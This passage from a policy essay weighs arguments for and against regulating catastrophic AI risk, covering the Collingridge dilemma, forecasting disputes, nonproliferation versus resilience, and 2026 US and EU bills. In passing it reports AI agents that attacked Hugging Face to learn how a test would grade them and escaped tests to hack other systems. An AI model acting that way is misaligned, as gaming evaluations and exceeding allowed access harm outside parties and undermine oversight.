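Restriction can also do irreversible harm. A later change in policy can't help a patient who died waiting for a drug, and officials who acquire emergency powers may keep them. These losses are smaller than extinction, but they still count against restriction. Precaution also needs some test of which dangers are credible, or it would forbid anything for which somebody can imagine a disastrous ending. It therefore still depends on probability, though it has the real advantage of needing only a rough estimate.

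### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a problem closely related to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. While a technology is young, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what the technology will do, businesses and daily life depend on it, so its course is harder to change.

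*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the tendency of legal institutions to fall behind technological change. If both apply to AI, a legislature that waits for clear evidence will act late, when acting has become very difficult. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because a developer loses most of its power to change course on the day it releases them.

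This argument supports early action only if early rules are roughly right. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, mentions that early efforts to regulate cyber activities sometimes overreached. Rules can also become entrenched, because companies that have paid to comply may welcome them as a barrier to newcomers.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests keeping regulation flexible and studying a technology's possible futures early, including which rules people would later accept. The dilemma is therefore a better argument for a licensing law that expires after three years than for a permanent ban. It is also a reason for governments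 to develop the ability to intervene, for example by training inspectors, before they decide how much to use it.

### No reference class and no tested model

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. Their fullest case is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they point out that nobody would take seriously an 80% chance of an alien landing just because two people had announced it. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic has to explain where the number comes from.

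One way to estimate a risk is to look at past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Possible reference classes for AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of them shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also work from a tested model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any observed. There is no such model for AI disasters, so people sometimes break a disaster into steps and multiply the chances, but this can produce badly wrong estimates. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had to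 survive six stages with a 50% chance at each (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). As titotal explains, the stages were probably not independent, since whatever helped Trump survive one would also help him survive the next. Similarly, an AI that could deceive its developers might also be good at evading everyone else.

That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record wouldn't validate it. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, the first would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second. A forecaster could therefore regularly rate one-in-a-million risks at 1% and still look almost perfect.

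They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and scoring rules can severely penalize forecasters who give a very low probability to something that then happens. The point about scoring is weak for extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more ordinary kind of risk, has the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Yet governments take nuclear war seriously. The project admits that AI is harder to forecast but calls this a difference of degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor also call the lack of a reference class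 a matter of degree. The difference is large, though, as estimates from the worried and sceptical groups in the institute's smaller project were about 170 times apart.

### Whether the true risk may be zero

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal this. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. They contrast this with a 10% chance of nuclear war, which mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation wouldn't remove much of the uncertainty.

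The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would give nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%, and a currently unknown fact, such as a leader's secret plan to invade a neighbour, could also determine whether a war happens. This is a good objection to a sharp line between the two kinds of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that research can resolve some questions more easily than others.

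A risk that may be zero can still be large in expectation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that catastrophic misalignment is impossible and a 10% chance that it has a 5% probability of killing everyone. The overall probability is 0.5%, and the expected loss is 40 million lives. The possibility that the risk is zero makes research more valuable, since a good result could remove the need for controls. Waiting for better measurements of the asteroid made sense because the possible impact was seven years away, but nobody knows how much time there is to study the risk from AI.

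Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero, mainly because organisations test systems on unimportant work first. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. OpenAI's agents later behaved somewhat like that robot when they attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test would grade them. The agents failed their test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected, but the failure harmed an outside company.

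The AI Futures Project compares dismissing speculative risks to a mistake made about Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "base-raters", who expected the worst outcomes not to happen because the world rarely changes quickly, with "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread in Wuhan. The growthers were right. The project accepts that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, and asks only that people not treat great uncertainty as proof of safety.

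The example is a good argument against complacency, but it is less useful for estimating the danger from AI. In 2020, people could compare the outbreak with earlier pandemics, and the growthers could extrapolate from weekly case counts. The closest equivalents for AI are measurements of its abilities, which don't show how often capable systems turn on people.

### Risks that may be decades away

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they foresee. They compare the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. The AI Futures Project guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor have a delay of 50 to 100 years in mind, though the two have never given a figure.

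The project expects the danger much sooner, but argues that even a later danger would matter because it would fall on today's children. It gives distant risks less weight, because they are harder to foresee and early efforts may be wasted, but it does not ignore them. How much less weight they should get depends on the policy being considered. For example, nobody in 1780 could have written sensible rules for power stations, but people could have funded research into electricity.

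### The liberty objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count requiring AI developers to have a licence as a restriction, but not spending public money on defences. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because the reasons for the bill would convince only people who already shared its premises.

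The AI Futures Project answers that the principle would rule out much that Narayanan and Kapoor want. They hope to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, for example, but reasonable people disagree about what counts as discrimination and what to do about it. Taken literally, the principle would indeed block many ordinary laws. A more modest version, that a government owes the people it restricts reasons they can examine, is more convincing. A safety researcher's private estimate of 10% fails that standard, but published tests in which agents repeatedly escape their monitors could meet it, even if some reasonable people remained unconvinced.

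People who never agreed to bear a risk also have a claim to liberty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Nobody could opt out of extinction the way a passenger can decline to fly. But the comparison assumes evidence like the crash records and engineering tests that aviation regulators have, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that kind of evidence is missing for AI.

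### Controls that add risk

A control that reduces one danger can increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limiting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, as reliance on Microsoft Windows did when worms spread in the 2000s.

Suppose that a control halves a 1% risk of catastrophe. It does net harm if it raises other risks of equal severity by more than half a percentage point in total. If the original risk is 10%, that threshold is five points, and if it is 0.01%, the threshold is only 0.005 points. People who disagree about the original risk will therefore disagree about this objection too.

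Severity also matters. Halving a 1% risk of catastrophe would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a side effect a tenth as bad, as long as the rise was less than five percentage points. But some of these other dangers are already likely. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts were not forecasting the effect of controls, but a control that gave governments much more power could raise that chance.

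The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely makes society more adaptable. It asks whether a government wanting to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also expects treaties and rules for large companies to reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misalignment. That may be true of a rule that binds the leading companies, but a licence that only they could afford would concentrate power further.

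### Tiny chances of vast harm

If a large enough harm can outweigh any doubt about its probability, the argument seems to justify anything. Some people count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction. If this adds 100 trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and a government would have to take every far-fetched theory of doom seriously. Philosophers call this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging". Narayanan and Kapoor note that calculations with infinite values lead to absurd conclusions.

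Far-fetched theories also support opposite policies. Someone can always imagine that banning AI would cause extinction, perhaps because only AI could have stopped a later plague, and nobody can say whether that one-in-a-billion chance is larger than the one-in-a-billion chance that AI itself would cause extinction.

This is a strong objection to relying on minute probabilities, but most of the people quoted here don't rely on them. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would mean an expected loss of 9.6 million lives among people now alive, if the catastrophe killed everyone. At that probability, the argument resembles the ordinary case for spending on rare disasters. The comparison no longer holds if a supporter, when challenged, falls back on a probability of one in a billion.

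### Who has to prove what

People who say the risk is negligible are also making an estimate, and it has no better reference class. Rejecting the invented control above because the danger is too small means believing that p is below 0.125%, which nobody can derive from past cases or a tested model either. The AI Futures Project sees a double standard in Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that AI will erode social trust, since they have no precise model of that danger. They could answer that social media and earlier technologies provide some precedent, but they reject comparisons this loose when the danger is extinction.

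Ignorance about a risk doesn't justify assuming it is zero, but supporters of control often make the opposite mistake of assuming it is substantial. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to prove that the danger is negligible to oppose a licence. Their liberty objection puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others, as courts do with censorship. Drug regulators put it on whoever wants to sell a product that might harm others. A company training a frontier model resembles both a publisher and a drug maker, so the choice of comparison largely determines whether the government or the company has to prove its case. But the burden of proof is a rule for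 what governments may do when the facts are unclear. It isn't evidence that AI is safe, and a policymaker who rejects a licence on grounds of liberty still has to decide how to prepare for the danger, for instance with measures that help whichever view is right.

The experts' median estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher if AI follows the rapid path than if it follows the slow one, so some of the disagreement may narrow by 2030, when people will be able to see which path it has taken. The much larger gap between the 20% and 0.12% groups may be harder to close, because they could see the same progress and still disagree about whether people can control the result.

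## What controls would cost, and resilience as the alternative

A control that reduces the risk of catastrophe may still not be worth adopting if it does a lot of damage, or if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both are true of nonproliferation, and they want governments to invest in resilience instead. They dispute premise 4, that controls come at an acceptable cost compared with the alternatives.

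### The case against nonproliferation

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open weights as versions of one policy. They expect governments to need increasingly harsh enforcement as training gets cheaper. In an invented example, a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and the price of matching it falls by two thirds a year. Matching it would then cost about $37 million in three years and $4 million in five. A regulator who began by inspecting a few companies' data centres would by then have to watch every university and medium-sized firm that can rent chips. Malicious developers would ignore the licensing rules.

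In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that restrictions would spread from open weights to ordinary paid access to closed models, and then to research. They ask supporters of control where they would stop, and whether they would, for example, restrict AI researchers from moving between countries. They also fear that the powers to restrict AI would become permanent, because AI won't be the last digital technology with both good and harmful uses. They note that the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance.

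The strength of this argument depends on how a law sets its threshold. A law that covers every model above a fixed level of danger will cover more people each year, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. But a law could instead cover only the few most capable models at any time and stop regulating older ones. The number of companies under supervision would then stay small, though the law would only delay the spread of each capability. The prediction that enforcement will grow ever harsher is therefore a good objection to keeping a capability secret for decades, but a weak objection to holding it back for six months while defenders prepare.

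Nonproliferation is also brittle, because one theft of a model's weights could defeat it. If five companies hold a dangerous model and each has a 3% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 53% (1 − 0.97²⁵). If only two companies hold it, the chance falls to about 26%, but those two companies share the whole market, and only their researchers can study the most capable models in depth. A government that tries to make nonproliferation less brittle may therefore concentrate power further.

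Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that nonproliferation draws attention away from defences that would limit the damage after a theft, such as better security at hospitals and power companies.

They also argue that nonproliferation could help produce the superintelligence that its supporters fear, because it is part of a wider habit of centralising decisions about safety. A developer that distrusts its users may train the model to judge which requests are safe, give it more private information to judge with, and build and manage large teams of agents itself. Each step gives AI systems more autonomy or access.

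That warning is fair for those design choices, but Narayanan and Kapoor's list of nonproliferation measures also includes removing dangerous abilities from a model, which makes the model less powerful. Export limits on chips don't give a model any autonomy either.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials with the power to decide which models people may use can abuse it. Kapoor and Narayanan cite as an example the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

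In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published its note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

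If the California court was right about the government's motives, the case is strong evidence that officials will use a broad power against a company that annoys them. The case also shows that courts are an unreliable check, since the outcome varied with the law the government used. A licensing law could give officials more power over a company, because one that loses its licence may have nothing to sell, while one that loses its military contracts still has other customers.

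But the Pentagon didn't need an AI law to do this. If Congress rejected every bill on frontier models, companies would be just as exposed to this kind of pressure. A statute might even protect them if it listed the only grounds on which the government may act.

The appeals court's reasoning should worry supporters of special control too. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, but supporters value closed models for that ability. The dispute was over limits Anthropic wanted on the use of its model, so officials with wide discretion could end up punishing developers for being careful.

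Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect, because a company can hardly prove that officials treated it worse than a rival if it can't see the standard they applied. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what is in the framework the government uses to evaluate frontier models. The group Protect Democracy sued and received 132 pages of records, which Marcus thinks reveal the framework only "very partly".

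Published criteria, written reasons, time limits and a quick appeal would reduce discretion, but they can also stop officials from acting when they should. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and blames the company's business interests. Anthropic is also suing the Pentagon, which gives it an obvious reason to want officials to have narrow powers, and the draft would have protected the company whichever motive mattered more.

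### What resilience involves

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a shock from the harm it may cause. For example, the theft of a model's weights is a shock, and harm follows if someone uses the model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital has to turn patients away. Resilience means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm they do cause.

Screening DNA orders is the clearest example in biology. Researchers usually order the DNA they need from companies that make it. Those that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate anything suspicious. Kapoor and Narayanan would add better tracking of dangerous materials, AI that assesses how risky a new compound is, and exercises in which trusted experts use AI to try to get past these defences.

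Screening is weak if it is voluntary, because a customer whom one company refuses can try another that doesn't screen. Governments can close that gap only by making every supplier screen. Such a rule is precautionary and burdens companies that have done nothing wrong, so it meets two of Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria for an extraordinary intervention. It is still much less intrusive than licensing frontier models, because it covers one narrow product and few honest customers would notice it. Resilience and control therefore differ partly in where governments apply the restriction.

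For hospitals, schools and small utilities, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend red-teaming with AI, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. They also want bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, to extend beyond technology companies' products. Project Glasswing found flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers could fix them, and a small water company with one technician would also struggle to keep up. It needs money for staff and new equipment at least as much as a longer list of flaws. A hospital also needs backups that an intruder can't reach, and nurses who have practised working without computers.

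Other measures help people notice trouble early. Incident reporting requires companies to tell a central body when something goes wrong, so that others can avoid the same mistake. Whistleblower protection stops an employer from punishing staff who report a danger, such as the employees who warned OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests. Early-warning systems monitor for signs of an attack or an outbreak before anyone knows its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. The existing database of AI incidents draws on news stories, so it omits incidents that journalists don't cover.

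These reporting duties need careful drafting. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still lacks a settled definition of what must be reported. A definition that covered every odd action by an agent would make the serious cases hard to find, while one that required proven damage would exclude most of the useful warnings.

### Four groups of measures

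Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If someone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency duties, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still useful |
| Specific defences | Early warning, incident reporting, protection for researchers and whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI | Still useful |
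| Spreading AI and authority over it | Open-weight releases, wide access to AI for defence, several competing regulators | Might make it harder to control |

They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on everything in the first three rows. They recommend that governments also pursue the measures in the last row, but cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

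This candour is unusual in the debate, but being ready to change course doesn't help much with open-weight releases. A government can't undo a release, whereas it can merge competing regulators or withdraw a subsidy within a few years.

People who fear superintelligence could accept three quarters of the list, at least in principle. But research, inspectors and hospital security compete for money with each other and with everything else a government funds, so even a measure that helps in every future can be a poor use of a particular budget.

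### Replies to the case for resilience

Governments have neglected resilience, according to its own advocates. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it "underwhelming". They explain that resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act on what they learn, and that the federal government is not known for doing any of this well. They also write that governments have long spent far too little on preventing pandemics. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can act alone, and more satisfying because it burdens the companies that create the danger.

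Critics judge nonproliferation by how it would work in practice, with leaks, smuggling and vindictive officials, so they should judge resilience the same way. A resilience policy does not protect a rural hospital that never receives the money. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, warning that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

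Some harms may also spread too fast for any recovery effort to keep up. If an outbreak starts with ten cases and doubles every three days, it will reach about 10,000 cases if officials need 30 days to contain it, but only about 320 if they need 15. Early warning is therefore very valuable against an outbreak like this. It would help much less against a computer worm that doubled every hour, because a single day's delay would allow 24 doublings.

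Recovery also requires people to still be in control. A power company can restore electricity after an attack, but people who had permanently lost control of a superintelligence could not rebuild as they do after a hurricane. For that danger, resilience has to mean stopping harm before it reaches that scale, which is possible only if oversight keeps up with AI agents. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, weaker for pandemics and weakest for loss of control.

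Governments can also combine controls with resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and delay helps most where defenders work quickly. Governments might hold back a model with new hacking abilities until the operators of hospitals and power grids had patched the flaws it found. The restriction would end on a fixed date unless officials justified extending it. Without a fixed date, slow defenders could keep a useful model off the market indefinitely.

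Only the resilience measures that spread AI widely conflict directly with control. The rest compete with it mainly for lawmakers' attention, and the worry that control distracts from resilience has some basis. In their statements in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise rules for AI companies but no money for the hospitals and utilities that an attacker might target.

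### Laws and bills in December 2026

American proposals became much stricter during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It included reporting duties, compulsory outside audits and whistleblower protections (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). It would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $100 million a year but no power to veto a model (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

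In July the two followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full name refers to oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

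| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power | Premise it strains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | In use, officially voluntary | Tests before release | 2: AI adds to what people could already do |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September | Veto over a release | 3: controls work |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Emergency order to stop a model | 1: ordinary remedies are too slow |
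| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Licence before release | 4: the cost is acceptable |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled in September | Halt, then a permanent ban | 1 and 3 |
| EU AI Act | In force, with new powers since August | Restricting or withdrawing a model | 3: controls work |

The testing framework depends mainly on premise 2, because testing is pointless unless a model might add something to what attackers can already do. It may no longer be accurate to call the framework "voluntary". Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that saw how the Pentagon treated Anthropic may not feel free to refuse.

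Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike the newer bills, the draft would have overridden state laws. Stan describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests. The negotiations had stalled by late September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

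Such a veto depends most on premise 3. Testers would have to recognise a dangerous model before its release, and blocking it would have to achieve something even though open-weight models follow within months.

The SAFE AI Act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Its emergency power applies when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", which is a narrow form of premise 1. If the danger is immediate, a court would probably be too slow. The main risk is that officials interpret "immediate" too broadly, so the due process promised in the bill will need detailed rules.

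Schiff's licensing system needs a stronger argument because every advanced model would have to wait for approval, including harmless ones. Its supporters have to show that the delay, the advantage to large companies and the extra discretion for officials are worth accepting, and that an emergency power wouldn't work nearly as well.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, and would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

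Part of the bill's definition is too loose for penalties like these. It covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on which humans are the benchmark and how broad the range is, a prosecutor could argue that this includes models already on sale. The other part describes the danger more directly, covering systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but there is no agreed test for that ability. The bill also stretches premise 3, because it aims to prevent superintelligence everywhere. To do this, Sanders and Casar propose international agreements and export controls, which would depend on China's cooperation or on a very large American lead in chips.

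The European Union already has legal powers that American lawmakers are still drafting. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

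Those investigations will test premise 3. The Commission can keep a closed model off the European market, and large companies want European customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale anywhere. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

None of the American bills described here had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the next one.

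### Measures that both camps accept

Kapoor and Narayanan name transparency, auditing and safe harbours for safety research as measures that both sides support. A safe harbour protects outside researchers who test a model in good faith. To find a hole in a model's safeguards, researchers usually have to try to get forbidden answers from it. This breaks most developers' terms of use, so without protection they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which appear in several of the American bills.

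Narayanan and Kapoor share many of their proposals with people who fear catastrophe far more. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for independent audits and mentioned whistleblower protections, but their main demand was that the government itself set binding safety standards. The public seems receptive to the general idea. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

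The two camps can agree on these measures because none of them requires much confidence in the four premises. The measures would also help settle the dispute. For example, audits could show whether monitors still catch agents' forbidden actions as the agents improve, and incident reports could show how often attackers use AI successfully.

Agreement weakens once a bill has to specify who audits developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a favourable report could help the developer in court. Using a government auditor avoids that conflict of interest but gives officials more of the discretion that critics fear.

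The camps also disagree about what should happen after a bad audit result. Supporters of control want the government to be able to stop the model's release. Kapoor and Narayanan think this power needs a much stronger justification, although they want developers to be liable for what their agents do. A law could require audits now and leave the power to block models for later, but somebody would still have to decide what to do if the first audit found a plainly dangerous model.
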